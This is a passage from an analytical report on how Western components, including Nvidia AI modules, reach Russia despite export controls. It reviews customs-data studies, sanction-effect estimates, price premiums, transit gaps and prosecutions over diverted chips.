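| Seller's country | 10.6% |
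| Country of dispatch | 21.7% |

The first share is high partly because the researchers chose the manufacturers in advance, so the others are more informative. At least 55% of the trade, about $160 million, was in goods made inside the coalition but sent to Russia from outside it. Germany alone made 28% of the goods, while the whole EU dispatched only 8.6%, so most of the German-made goods must have been shipped from outside the EU. Many of the sellers were in China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

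According to the last two rows, twice as much of the trade left from coalition countries as coalition companies sold, so at least 11% of it was shipped from a coalition country but invoiced by a company elsewhere. A customs officer at the port could in principle have stopped these goods. Some of them may have been legal, though, because South Korea had not yet imposed comprehensive restrictions on machine tools.

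Civilian use is also less of a problem with machine tools. The study estimates that arms makers use 70–80% of such machines in Russia.

Chips may never enter a coalition country. American customs officers cannot inspect a chip that goes from Malaysia to Hong Kong and then to Moscow, for example. Russia imported $269 million of battlefield goods made by Analog Devices, an American company, in the ten months. Only 8% of the company's products were made in the United States, while 75% came from China, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates handled most sales.

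Hong Kong was a centre of the electronics trade long before the war, so a warehouse there is not suspicious in itself. The change in sellers is better evidence, as EU companies used to make a large share of the sales to Russia but by 2023 had almost disappeared from the trade in brands found in weapons. Some routes are also hard to explain commercially. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments products reached Russia from the Maldives, which has no chip industry and is not on the way from Malaysia to Russia.

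Tordan Industries in Hong Kong was one of the largest sellers of these two brands, with $16.5 million in sales over ten months. The researchers found that it shared an address with a Russian company that helps other Russian companies do business in Hong Kong, including by providing nominal founders and shareholders. They call Tordan a shell company. A shared address is fairly weak evidence of that, but the services the Russian company offers make it stronger.

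Tordan is one of many sellers. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* draws on more than 295,000 trade records covering only Tier 1 goods from Chinese companies.

The customs records show who made a good and who sold it last, but not whether the maker knew where it was going. Bilousova and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they write that the big technology companies "continue to trade with Russia through third-country intermediaries". Elsewhere they acknowledge this limit with the phrase "knowingly or not", and add that some of the trade may have been exempt from the controls.

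### What economists found in similar records

Economists try to estimate the effect of sanctions on imports by comparing sanctioned goods with similar unsanctioned goods. Import totals don't show that effect because Russia's demand for electronics rose during the war, and imports might have doubled without sanctions.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of export bans with Russian customs records in *Trade Sanctions*, a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. They recorded which country had banned the export of which product and when, about 72,000 combinations, and matched these bans to customs transactions.

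The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that imports of a banned German pump fall from $100,000 to $30,000, while imports of similar goods outside the ban fall from $100,000 to $80,000. The war alone might have reduced the pump's imports to $80,000. The estimated effect of the ban is the further drop from $80,000 to $30,000, or about 62%.

The actual model does this for all products and countries at once:

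log(imports) = θ × (banned, after the invasion) + product–country effect + product–quarter effect + country–quarter effect + error

The product–country effect accounts for lasting differences between suppliers, such as Russia always having bought more pumps from Germany than from Portugal. The product–quarter effect removes changes that affect a product from every country, such as a wartime rush for microchips. The country–quarter effect removes changes that affect all trade with one country, such as German firms leaving Russia altogether. The remaining term, θ, is the effect of the ban. Its estimate is −0.962, and since e^−0.962 is about 0.38, imports of banned goods fell by 62%.

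Before the invasion, the two groups of goods had moved in parallel, which makes the comparison more credible. But Russia made up some of the loss by importing about 150% more of the banned products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey. Across all countries, Egorov and colleagues found a fall of 27%.

*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the American Economic Association's 2025 conference, uses the trademarks in the customs declarations to distinguish Western-branded phones made in China from Huawei phones made there. The country of production is the same for both, so it cannot separate them.

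The goods of one American electronics brand had always come from factories in China, India or Vietnam, but before 2022 a trading company in Ireland handled nearly all the sales to Russia. After the invasion, the Irish sales almost vanished, and traders in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and elsewhere replaced them. Total imports of the brand returned to about their old level, possibly from the same factories.

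In *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief from the French research institute CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) used monthly totals for each product rather than individual transactions. They asked how often new suppliers had fully replaced the quantities Russia no longer got from sanctioning countries.

| Study | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | Banned goods from the countries that banned them | Down 62% |
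| Egorov and colleagues | The same products from all countries | Down 27% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Lost direct trade replaced by the same Western brands through intermediaries | About a fifth |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Lost direct trade replaced by other brands | 23% for dual-use goods, 39% for industrial goods |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Sanctioned products fully replaced | 37% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority-list products fully replaced | 73% |

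Egorov and colleagues found that nearly all of the extra trade from friendly countries consisted of rerouted goods made somewhere else, while Chupilkin and colleagues found that switching to other brands replaced more of the lost trade than rerouting did. They seem to disagree about how Russia adapted, probably in part because a model in logarithms measures proportional changes. Rerouting was very small before the war, so even a modest increase in dollars was enormous in percentage terms. Trade in Chinese goods started from a much higher level and could grow by billions of dollars with a smaller percentage rise.

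Missing brand names in the trademark data could also exaggerate Russia's switch to non-Western suppliers. About 35% of imports by value have no recorded brand, and the researchers generally count these as non-Western. If smugglers leave the brand off a shipment of Intel chips, Russia appears to have switched suppliers. But the share of goods without a brand did not rise in 2022, so missing brands are unlikely to explain much of the apparent switch.

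A manufacturer's withdrawal from Russia seems to reduce the flow of its goods into the country but can't end it alone. Imports fell most for brands whose owners had announced a complete withdrawal. But the share sold through intermediaries also rose most for these brands, by 44 percentage points, compared with 21 for companies that had only paused new investment or carried on much as before.

All three studies rely on Russian customs declarations, so their agreement doesn't show that those records are complete. Egorov and colleagues therefore also examined company accounts. Russian firms that had imported goods before the war that were later banned lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Such losses would be hard to explain if smuggling had fully replaced the imports that disappeared from the customs data.

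The results for weapons are much less encouraging. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the critical components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified in Russian weapons. The value of these imports rose relative to other goods, but their weight rose less, which suggests higher prices. This fits Emlinger and Lefebvre's finding that Russia found new suppliers for priority goods about twice as often as for sanctioned goods in general.

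The bias towards parts that Russia can still get may make this picture somewhat too bleak. But the bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the priority codes are broad and most have been on the list since 2023. The more likely reason is that Russia put its effort into the goods it needed most. Arms factories need relatively few chips and can pay well for them, while a maker of industrial pumps may give up.

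Companies connected with the military did suffer in other ways. Their imports of banned goods fell about as much as other companies' did, and their revenue also fell. But this group includes any firm that had ever held a military procurement contract. It contains more than 24,000 suppliers, many of which probably make things like boots or office furniture. The finding is evidence of a burden on the army's suppliers in general, but much weaker evidence about missile production.

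### Using banks to enforce controls

Bilousova and colleagues propose that banks help trace this trade, and Ribakova, a co-author of the study, later made the same proposal to the US Senate. One advantage is that a bank could block a payment before the goods move, whereas a recovered chip becomes evidence only after the weapon has been used.

In May 2023, American authorities gave banks the nine priority codes to help them decide which customers needed closer checks. A bank could ask, for example, why a new Hong Kong company with no website had suddenly begun buying large quantities of processors.

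The main difficulty is that banks usually don't know what their customers are buying. In trade finance, such as a letter of credit, the bank sees documents describing the goods before it pays the seller, but an ordinary transfer carries little more than names, account numbers, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. A bank handling an ordinary transfer doesn't see an HS code, so the nine codes are of little use to it. Bilousova and colleagues therefore want governments to change the law so that banks can obtain details of the goods.

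Even with that information, each bank would see only a small part of the route. Suppose a German distributor sells chips to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells them to a second trader in Shenzhen, who sells them to a company in St Petersburg. The German bank sees a payment from Hong Kong, with no sign of Russia. The payment from St Petersburg goes to a bank in Shenzhen, which doesn't answer to German regulators. The study found that some of this trade went through up to five intermediaries.

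American authorities have more influence if traders pay in dollars, because these payments usually pass through a bank in the United States. But traders can use other currencies. Chupilkin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the use of non-Western currencies in trade with Russia had grown in response to sanctions.

Banks would also face many false alarms, because the codes cover home routers as well as missile parts and most individual shipments are small. A list of known smuggling routes would not help for long either. Chupilkin and colleagues found that 69% of Russian importers had used a new combination of brand, product and exporting country since the invasion.

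Bilousova and colleagues suggest a shared database of companies and the people behind them. They argue that new companies are easy to register, but only a limited number of people run such schemes. The proposal is sensible, but traders might respond by having a nominal founder sign the papers, as the business at Tordan's address shows. The database would then list the wrong person.

Bank records helped investigators find the importer behind the Orlan-10. But those records showed payments between companies inside Russia, which a bank in Frankfurt or New York would not have seen.

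## Measuring the trade after Russia hid its records

The detailed declarations behind the 2023 import study have since become hard to get. Russia's customs service had already stopped publishing its trade figures in April 2022. Its head, Vladimir Bulavin, called this "a temporary measure" that would prevent "incorrect estimates, speculation and discrepancies in imports", The Moscow Times reported.

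The service has resumed publishing totals for broad categories. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Russia imported $161 billion of goods in the first half of 2026, 14% more than a year earlier. Machinery, equipment and vehicles made up about half, but that category is too broad to show whether Russia is getting more microchips.

For a while, leaked and resold transaction-level records filled the gap. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the first of a quarterly series from the KSE Institute, write that since 2023 these records have been too incomplete to map the whole trade. They can still show that a particular delivery happened, and reporters used records up to March 2025 to investigate the Geran-2. But any total drawn from them is now only a minimum, and a brand missing from them may still be reaching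 Russia. This weakens the Kyiv Independent's view that an Austrian encoder entered Russia inside another device, which relied partly on the brand being missing from the records.

### About 180 categories at zero

The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025) reports that the 2025 records show zero for about 180 types of high-tech and industrial goods, including integrated circuits, routers, video cameras, navigation devices and chipmaking machines. The monthly records suggest that the codes for these goods all disappeared at the end of 2024.

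Specialised chip importers disappeared from the customs records, although tax data gave no sign that they had closed or lost much business. Importers have mislabelled goods before, and The Insider once found Iranian Shahed drones declared as motor boats. But mislabelling would not explain the disappearance, because a trader who declared chips as nails would still appear in the records with about the same turnover.

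The Insider concludes that customs officers still process these declarations but the central database no longer keeps them. Deliberate concealment seems the best explanation, because the gap opened all at once and covers goods under EU or US restrictions. How officials conceal the records is more of a guess.

The same article says that Russia imported more than $5.7 billion of sanctioned goods in the first quarter of 2025, slightly above the quarterly average for 2024. That would mean the trade continued at about its 2024 level, but the article doesn't explain how the total was calculated when so many codes were at zero.

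### Counting exports to Russia instead

Risinger and colleagues therefore use the exports to Russia that other countries report to UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, and add up those under the codes on the Common High Priority List. China had not yet sent the UN its 2025 figures, so they took those from Chinese customs. The think tank Bruegel keeps a similar count of all Russian trade, using data from 38 countries, in its *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022).

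The countries with usable data account for 97–98% of Russia's total imports. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the figure covers everything from shoes to cars. Traders have much more reason to send missile parts through a country that doesn't publish its exports. Risinger and colleagues list several gaps:

| Exporter | Gap in the data | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No figures by product | About 5% of Russia's priority goods in 2023 |
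| Kazakhstan | Nothing after February 2024 | A growing source of bearings and optical parts |
| Thailand | Nothing after February 2025 | Its last reported month was its highest, at $32 million |
| Vietnam | Nothing after December 2023 | Its exports had already fallen steeply |
| Taiwan and the Maldives | No monthly figures in Comtrade | A major chip producer and a known transshipment point |

Exports to the large trading hubs cause a different problem, because the diverted share can be too small to show up in the totals. Suppose, for illustration, that coalition countries sell Hong Kong $5 billion of chips a month and that $50 million worth, or 1%, continues to Russia. If Hong Kong's purchases normally rise or fall by 5% from month to month, no one could detect the diversion from the total. In a small economy such as Kyrgyzstan, an extra $50 million a month would be obvious.

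Exporters and governments also have a reason to hide this trade, since the coalition threatens to punish those who supply Russia. If a Hong Kong trader declares a false destination but the Russian buyer declares the true origin, the shipment appears only in Russia's records.

### The first two trackers

With these data, Risinger and colleagues found that the value of Russia's imports of priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. Direct exports from the coalition had almost disappeared, and China supplied about 75% of the remaining imports. The second issue of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) puts China's share before the war at about 25–30%.

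The results varied by type of good. Before the war, most of Russia's Tier 1 microelectronics came from the Netherlands. These Dutch exports rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling. Hong Kong then became the main source, but its reported exports barely replaced the Dutch ones. Russia did better with bearings and optical parts, which it bought from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.

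Partner statistics work well when the exporting country reports quickly and its usual trade with Russia is small. India is the clearest example. In 2023 it typically sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of Tier 3.A goods, which include transistors, navigation equipment and cameras. These exports reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, more than those of any other country except China. In September they fell to $7 million.

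Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to American pressure. An executive order in December 2023 let the United States punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. In July 2024 Wally Adeyemo, then deputy treasury secretary, reportedly sent India's banking association a warning letter.

The timing fits fairly well, although exports kept growing for a month after the letter. Orders that banks had already agreed to finance could explain the delay. The figures can't show whether Russia lost access to these goods or got them through another country, and the United Arab Emirates, for one, would not have reported the sales.

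### A very different estimate in October

The third tracker compared partner statistics with individual import transactions. The KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume of military-use* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's recorded exports of priority goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, while the real volume may have roughly doubled. For the electronics in Tiers 1, 2 and 3.A, the transactions suggest volumes three to four times higher than officially recorded exports.

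The KSE Institute estimates the possible gap at $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, compared with less than $1 billion for coalition countries. Nearly all of China's gap is in microelectronics. China's share of the whole trade falls to between 50% and 70%, depending on the month, because Hong Kong supplied much more than it reported.

In the second tracker, Russia had increased its imports only of machine tools, and microelectronics looked the hardest for it to replace. In the third, which uses better data, microelectronics are the only tier in which estimated volumes have consistently exceeded pre-war levels.

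An earlier paper, *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, found the same contradiction. Exports of Tier 1 goods to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of the pre-invasion level in UN data, but Russian customs records showed a clear rise in imports of the same goods after March 2022, mostly from Hong Kong and China.

This is the main reason the first two trackers found a fall of more than half, while the 2023 study, which used Russian records, found one of only 10%. The undercount can be estimated from S&P Global (2024), which uses trading partners' records to put Russia's imports of priority goods at $1.44 billion in the three months to July 2024, down 21.7% from a year earlier. That implies about $1.84 billion for the same months of 2023, or $613 million a month. Russian records for January to October 2023 average $877 million a month, so the partner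 figures seem to omit about 30% of the trade.

The match isn't exact, since the months differ and the priority list had grown from 45 codes to 50. Import values also include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but Risinger and colleagues say the underreporting is much larger than that difference would explain.

The two findings also cover different periods. The trackers' "extended period" includes the spring of 2022, when imports had collapsed, while the 10% figure covers the recovery that followed. The third tracker suggests that Russia may have imported at least as much in 2023 as before the war, and that a decline followed in 2024. "Down by more than half" therefore better describes what other countries reported selling to Russia than what Russia received.

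### Did electronics imports collapse in 2024?

The Insider had also reported a dramatic fall in 2024, based on Russian customs records. These are the main figures in The Insider's *Tightening loopholes*, where "third countries" means friendly or neutral countries other than China and Russia's customs-union partners:

| Imports | 2023 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industrial goods studied | $11 billion | $7.7 billion | 30% |
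| Electronics from China | $1.6 billion | $260 million | 84% |
| Integrated circuits from third countries | $1 billion | $44 million | 96% |
| Intel products from third countries | $235 million | $7 million | 97% |

The article gives several possible reasons, including tighter enforcement, Chinese banks that were reluctant to process payments, factories that had already bought the machines they needed, and undeclared smuggling.

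The Insider's selection of shipments may have exaggerated the fall. It counted only those worth more than $20,000, or more than $100,000 if they came from customs-union countries. Yet the average declaration for priority goods in 2023 was worth at most $11,000, so the analysis left out the typical shipment. If importers began splitting $30,000 deliveries into two of $15,000, the count would fall even though the same chips arrived.

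The list of leading suppliers also gives reason to doubt the records. In 2024 the top electronics exporter from China was Nekom, a little-known Hong Kong firm that makes custom circuit boards, and several of the next largest were also board makers. The Insider takes this as a sign that Russia had begun to order ready-made electronics instead of branded chips. That could be right, but board makers would also top the list if many chip shipments were missing from the records. The records still include some chips, since Texas Instruments was in the top five.

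The Insider reports that the 180 categories disappeared at the end of 2024, too late to explain a fall over the whole year. But Risinger and colleagues found that the records became incomplete after 2023, so many entries could have been missing before the categories disappeared entirely.

Data from outside Russia also show a fall in 2024, but a much smaller one. US Commerce Department figures reported by The Japan Times (2024) show that shipments of priority goods to Russia through Hong Kong fell 28% between January and May, and those through mainland China fell 19%. S&P Global's estimate for the three months to July is similar.

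These totals don't rule out a collapse limited to electronics. A fall from $1.6 billion to $260 million a year is a drop of about $335 million a quarter, or 18% of S&P Global's total for the same quarter of 2023. The fall in circuits from third countries would add another 13%. The combined 31% is larger than the 21.7% decline S&P Global found, but India's surge that summer could account for some of the difference.

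The Hong Kong figure is more informative because Hong Kong had become Russia's main source of chips. Russia's chip imports are unlikely to have fallen by 96% while Hong Kong's trade in priority goods fell by only 28%, unless most of the fall came later in the year. A collapse would also contradict the KSE Institute's finding that microelectronics imports stayed above pre-war levels.

Some of the decline in 2024 was therefore probably real, perhaps a fifth to a quarter for priority goods as a whole. The near-disappearance of chips probably resulted mostly from missing entries, smaller shipments and smuggling. Even the decline in the third tracker might be partly artificial, since it also uses transaction records that became less complete around then.

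### What Russia pays

Prices may show the effect of controls even when quantities are uncertain. The price premium is the percentage by which Russia's price exceeds what other buyers pay. If others pay $10 for a bearing, the premium is 100% when Russia pays $20 and 300% when it pays $40.

Three widely quoted findings seem to disagree about the size of this effect. Two come from Risinger and Hilgenstock, and the third comes from a BOFIT study reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

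| Finding | Price measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| About 300% in 2025 | Russia's purchases of priority goods from China | What China's other customers paid |
| Under 50% for most of the war | Russia's purchases of priority goods from all suppliers | What all other importers paid all exporters |
| 87% from 2021 to 2024 | Russia's purchases of controlled goods from China | Russia's own price in 2021 |

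The first two findings use different benchmarks. Suppose China charges most customers $10 for a component and charges Russia $40, a premium of 300%. German and Japanese versions cost more, so the average price outside Russia is $25. Russia buys three-quarters of its components from China for $40 and the rest elsewhere for $20, so it pays $35 on average, which is 40% above the average price outside Russia. Both premiums are correct because the first compares Russia's price with what China charges most other customers, and the second compares Russia's average price with the average across all suppliers.

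The 87% is a price rise over time. If everyone paid $10 in 2021, Russia would have paid $18.70 in 2024. Chinese exporters raised the price of similar goods by 9% for other countries, which would have paid $10.90, so Russia's premium in 2024 would be about 72%. But Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. If Russia's price then was $20 instead of $10, the same 87% rise would bring it to $37.40, and the premium to 243%. The remaining difference could easily come from the extra year or from the goods covered.

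Fortune (2025) describes the 87% as a median and says the 9% applies to sanctioned goods that Russia bought from other countries. The claim about the 9% is probably a misreading. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that the same study found that prices of controlled goods from 14 countries rose by 75% on average, and that Turkey charged Russian buyers 25–55% more. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a rise of only 9% outside China.

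A more serious problem is that trade statistics contain values and quantities but no prices. Researchers estimate prices by dividing value by quantity, so the estimate also rises when buyers choose a better product. If China's other customers buy simple $20,000 lathes and Russia buys $80,000 precision machines, Russia appears to pay a 300% premium even if everyone pays the list price.

This could matter a lot for machine tools, where the premium on Chinese exports also settled near 300%. The Insider found that the Japanese toolmaker Tsugami's shipments to Russia through China rose about 150-fold between 2021 and 2024. China's export figures don't separate a Japanese-brand machine from a cheaper Chinese one under the same code.

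Risinger and Hilgenstock acknowledge that their results depend heavily on choices such as how to combine different goods and handle extreme values. They also found the premium on Chinese goods was smallest in Tiers 1 and 2, which include the chips and satellite-navigation equipment found in missiles. The results therefore don't show that a missile factory pays four times the normal price for its processors.

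Between 2021 and 2024 the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76%, but the number sold fell by 13%, so dollar values alone would show a growing trade. The average price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02). If wartime demand alone had driven up the price, Russia would probably have bought more bearings. The fall in quantity suggests that bearings had become harder to get.

In the BOFIT study *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) conclude that the sanctions have been effective in limiting Russia's access to the goods they cover. The study concentrated on machinery and mechanical appliances, according to Ukrinform. That category includes bearings and machine tools but not microchips, so the conclusion is better supported for factory equipment than for electronics.

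### Goods that vanish on the way to Kazakhstan

Researchers can also find hidden trade by comparing two countries' records of the same shipments. When a lorry leaves Germany for Kazakhstan, Germany records an export to Kazakhstan, but the lorry can drive through Russia on the way. If the cargo stays in Russia, Kazakhstan never records an import.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, used this comparison for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which all belong to a customs-free bloc with Russia. For each product, exporter and year, they calculated:

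log(imports the destination recorded ÷ exports the EU country or Britain recorded)

The measure is the logarithm of the destination's recorded imports divided by the exporter's recorded exports. It is zero if both sides record $10 million, and about −0.69 if the exporter records $30 million and the destination only $15 million. Small differences are normal because import values include transport costs and some goods leave in one year and arrive in the next. The researchers therefore used annual totals and looked for a sudden change.

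The result stayed close to zero from 2017 to 2021, then fell by more than 0.4 in 2022 and fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of those two years, about half of the abnormal increase in exports from the EU and Britain to the three countries.

The gap opened in 2022 and was larger for sanctioned goods. Poor record-keeping or ordinary smuggling into Kyrgyzstan could also create a gap, but neither would easily explain that timing or pattern. Compared with unsanctioned goods, the ratio fell by roughly a further 30% for industrial goods and 18% for dual-use goods. The effect was about a tenth as large in neutral countries that border the bloc but don't belong to it, where border officers probably record whether the goods leave.

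The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods that June. The missing trade in dual-use goods then declined somewhat relative to other goods, which is modest evidence that the ban helped.

The increase in sanctioned exports to the three countries, including the missing goods, was worth only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia, though for some products it replaced a much larger share. Risinger and Hilgenstock also found little evidence of large-scale diversion through the bloc, apart from a rise in exports of network equipment from Sweden, the United States and Latvia.

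The same test would not find chips that pass through Hong Kong, because they do arrive there and both sides record the first sale correctly. The diversion happens afterwards.

### Whether the controls have worked

Those who think the controls have worked emphasise that Russia pays more and gets less. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) finds that other suppliers replaced much of the lost volume, but at significantly higher prices, especially for strategic goods. The cost to French exporters was small overall, though a few firms and sectors bore most of it. According to Ukrinform, a Western sanctions official told the Financial Times that Chinese companies "fleecing the Russians" was "a pretty good outcome".

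Those who think the controls have failed point to Russia's production of Kh-101 missiles and Geran-2 drones, which rose steeply after the invasion. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) write in *China's Support for Russia* that Russia's arms industry has proved more resilient than most analysts expected in 2022, largely because of China. Brooks (2026) argues in *The Dark Side of China's Export Boom* that Chinese exports to Russia are surging, both directly and through Central Asia, and that EU countries enforce sanctions weakly. His argument covers goods of all kinds, so it is weaker evidence about weapon parts.

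Both sets of facts can be true because weapons use such a small part of the trade. If each of the roughly 34,000 Geran-2s launched in 2025 contained 294 foreign parts, like the Alabuga drone that Ukrainian intelligence examined, Russia needed about 10 million parts. At an assumed average of $5 each, they would cost $50 million, or about 0.5% of Russia's imports of priority goods, which ran at about $10.5 billion a year in 2023. Even with a 300% premium, they would cost $200 million, or about 2%.

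The state can afford that, so total imports could fall by half without reducing drone production. There is stronger evidence that the bans hurt ordinary companies. The bans covered goods worth 36% of Russia's pre-war imports, according to Egorov and colleagues, and firms that had relied on those goods lost revenue.

But rising output doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Russia might have built more missiles without them. It had greatly increased military spending and had strong reasons to expand production. Reported shortages at missile factories and the uneven results of Russian-made substitutes suggest that some parts were hard to replace. No one has published a convincing estimate of how many weapons Russia would have built with free access to Western parts.

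The KSE Institute says the 2022 controls were meant to reduce Russia's ability to fight in Ukraine, and the evidence so far is fairly disappointing by that standard. The controls made the war more expensive and probably slowed some production, but they did not stop the supply of chips. The best recent estimate is that more microelectronics reached Russia than before the invasion.

Pressure on third countries has produced some of the clearest results. Turkey's exports of priority goods to Russia fell by 78% in the year to summer 2024, according to S&P Global, and India's fell by 95% in a single month. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a modelling study published by the Bank of Finland, finds that extending export bans to third countries reduced Russia's imports of critical technologies. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting of sanctioned goods that usually depend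 on trade finance, which suggests that banks can help limit rerouting.

China is much harder to pressure than Turkey or India. Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the Chinese premium after the American threat to foreign banks in December 2023. Deryugina and Shepotylo think the EU has more influence than it uses, since it bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025. They propose giving China better access to European markets if it verifiably ends military-relevant support for Russia, and penalizing it if it does not. China could retaliate by restricting critical minerals, so they also recommend stockpiling them. Their plan would need a permanent EU unit to monitor Chinese exports to Russia and the transshipment hubs. That unit would face the same gaps in the data that others do.

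A source close to the Russian government told Reuters that without Chinese technology "we would not have been able to make a single missile". In November 2026 China imposed new controls on parts that Russia uses to build and operate Shahed-type drones, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). If China enforces them, its recorded exports of these parts to Russia will probably fall even if the parts keep arriving, because traders can declare another destination. The number of drones Russia launches over the following months, and the parts found in them, would be better evidence of whether the supply has fallen.

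## Diverted AI chips: what investigators have found and how

In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence announced that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained an Nvidia Jetson. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. The Jetson is a palm-sized computer for robots, drones and student projects. It can recognise objects in a camera image but could not train a large model.

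Ukrainian specialists found the module in the usual way, by opening the weapon and reading the markings. Diverted AI chips are mostly in data centres that outside investigators can't enter, so the cases involving them began with other kinds of evidence.

The agency used the missile find to call for tighter sanctions, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that the module was a Jetson Orin NX, which came out a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales there. The module therefore can't have come from pre-war stock. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* adds that markings on the processor suggest it was packaged as recently as October 2025, less than 11 months before the announcement.

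Nvidia replied that Jetson Orin modules are consumer-grade products for civil use, that resellers widely offer used ones, and that it cannot track products after selling them. It said it would act against any customer it found breaking US export controls. The module seems at least as likely to have come new from a reseller as second-hand, because someone would have had to buy, use and resell a second-hand one, and Russia would have had to build it into a missile, within those 11 months.

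The first sale was probably legal, because the United States does not typically restrict low-power modules like this one, which hobbyists around the world buy off the shelf. Sending one to Russia, however, requires a licence.

### Jetsons in Russian drones

Ukrainian intelligence had already found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the V2U, an attack drone that picks out targets by image recognition. The module was inside a small computer made by the Chinese company Leetop, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Defence Blog identifies the computer as Leetop's A203, while TechSpot identifies it as the A603. Like the Austrian encoders inside Chinese servo drives, the Nvidia part could have passed through Russian customs without its brand appearing in the records.

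The evidence for two other drones is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relies on a LinkedIn post by a Ukrainian major general, who wrote that a Shahed variant called the MS001 uses a Jetson Orin. The investigative group InformNapalm analysed internal documents and emails from Albatros, a sanctioned Russian drone maker, and concluded that the company used Jetsons in its M5 drone and had worked with Nvidia since at least 2016. UAS Vision's *NVIDIA Technology Found in Russian Military Drones* mentions a February 2024 email inviting Albatros to an Nvidia conference. Technology companies send such invitations in very large numbers, so the email may show poor screening of a mailing list, but it doesn't show that Nvidia sold the company anything.

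According to TechSpot, "US investigators" estimated that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through grey-market routes in 2023. If that is roughly right, a single Indian company sent Russia far more in 2024.

### AI servers from an Indian drug company

Bloomberg reported in October 2024, based on trade records, that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year. Their declared value was about $300 million, or $270,000 per server. The model, the PowerEdge XE9680, holds eight AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, so the shipments could have contained almost 9,000 chips.

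The records identified the product as servers, which a drug company has no obvious reason to trade. They listed Russian trading companies as the buyers but did not show who ended up using the servers. India is outside the sanctions coalition, so Indian law may have allowed the trade, but American re-export rules still apply to American servers in India.

These shipments may also explain the brief surge in India's reported exports of Tier 3.A goods to Russia, which peaked at $137 million in August 2024. Tier 3.A includes processing units for computers, and the timing and value of the shipments are consistent with the surge. If Shreya declared its servers under the code for those units, much of the surge was data-centre equipment and is poor evidence about the supply of missile parts.

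### Singapore prosecutes a lie to the supplier

China is a much larger market for diverted AI chips than Russia. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China since October 2022 and has widened the controls several times (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But until November 2026, American exporters could generally send the same chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence.

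In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. The investigation began with an anonymous tip. In March the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers came from the American server makers Dell and Super Micro and probably contained Nvidia chips. He said the transactions were worth about $390 million.

Prosecutors accused the men only of deceiving the suppliers about who would use the servers, so they didn't have to prove that any chip reached China. Shanmugam said at the time that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. News reports nevertheless often treat the case as proof of smuggling to China.

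### Operation Gatekeeper and other American cases

The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty that October to charges over Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said the company and Hsu had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

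The investigators could use bank transfers, shipping papers and the goods themselves. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Houston case that matches this operation, in which prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a US warehouse with those of a brand that does not exist. Nvidia said in response to Gatekeeper that even sales of its older products on the secondary market face strict scrutiny. The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it does not show how much reached China.

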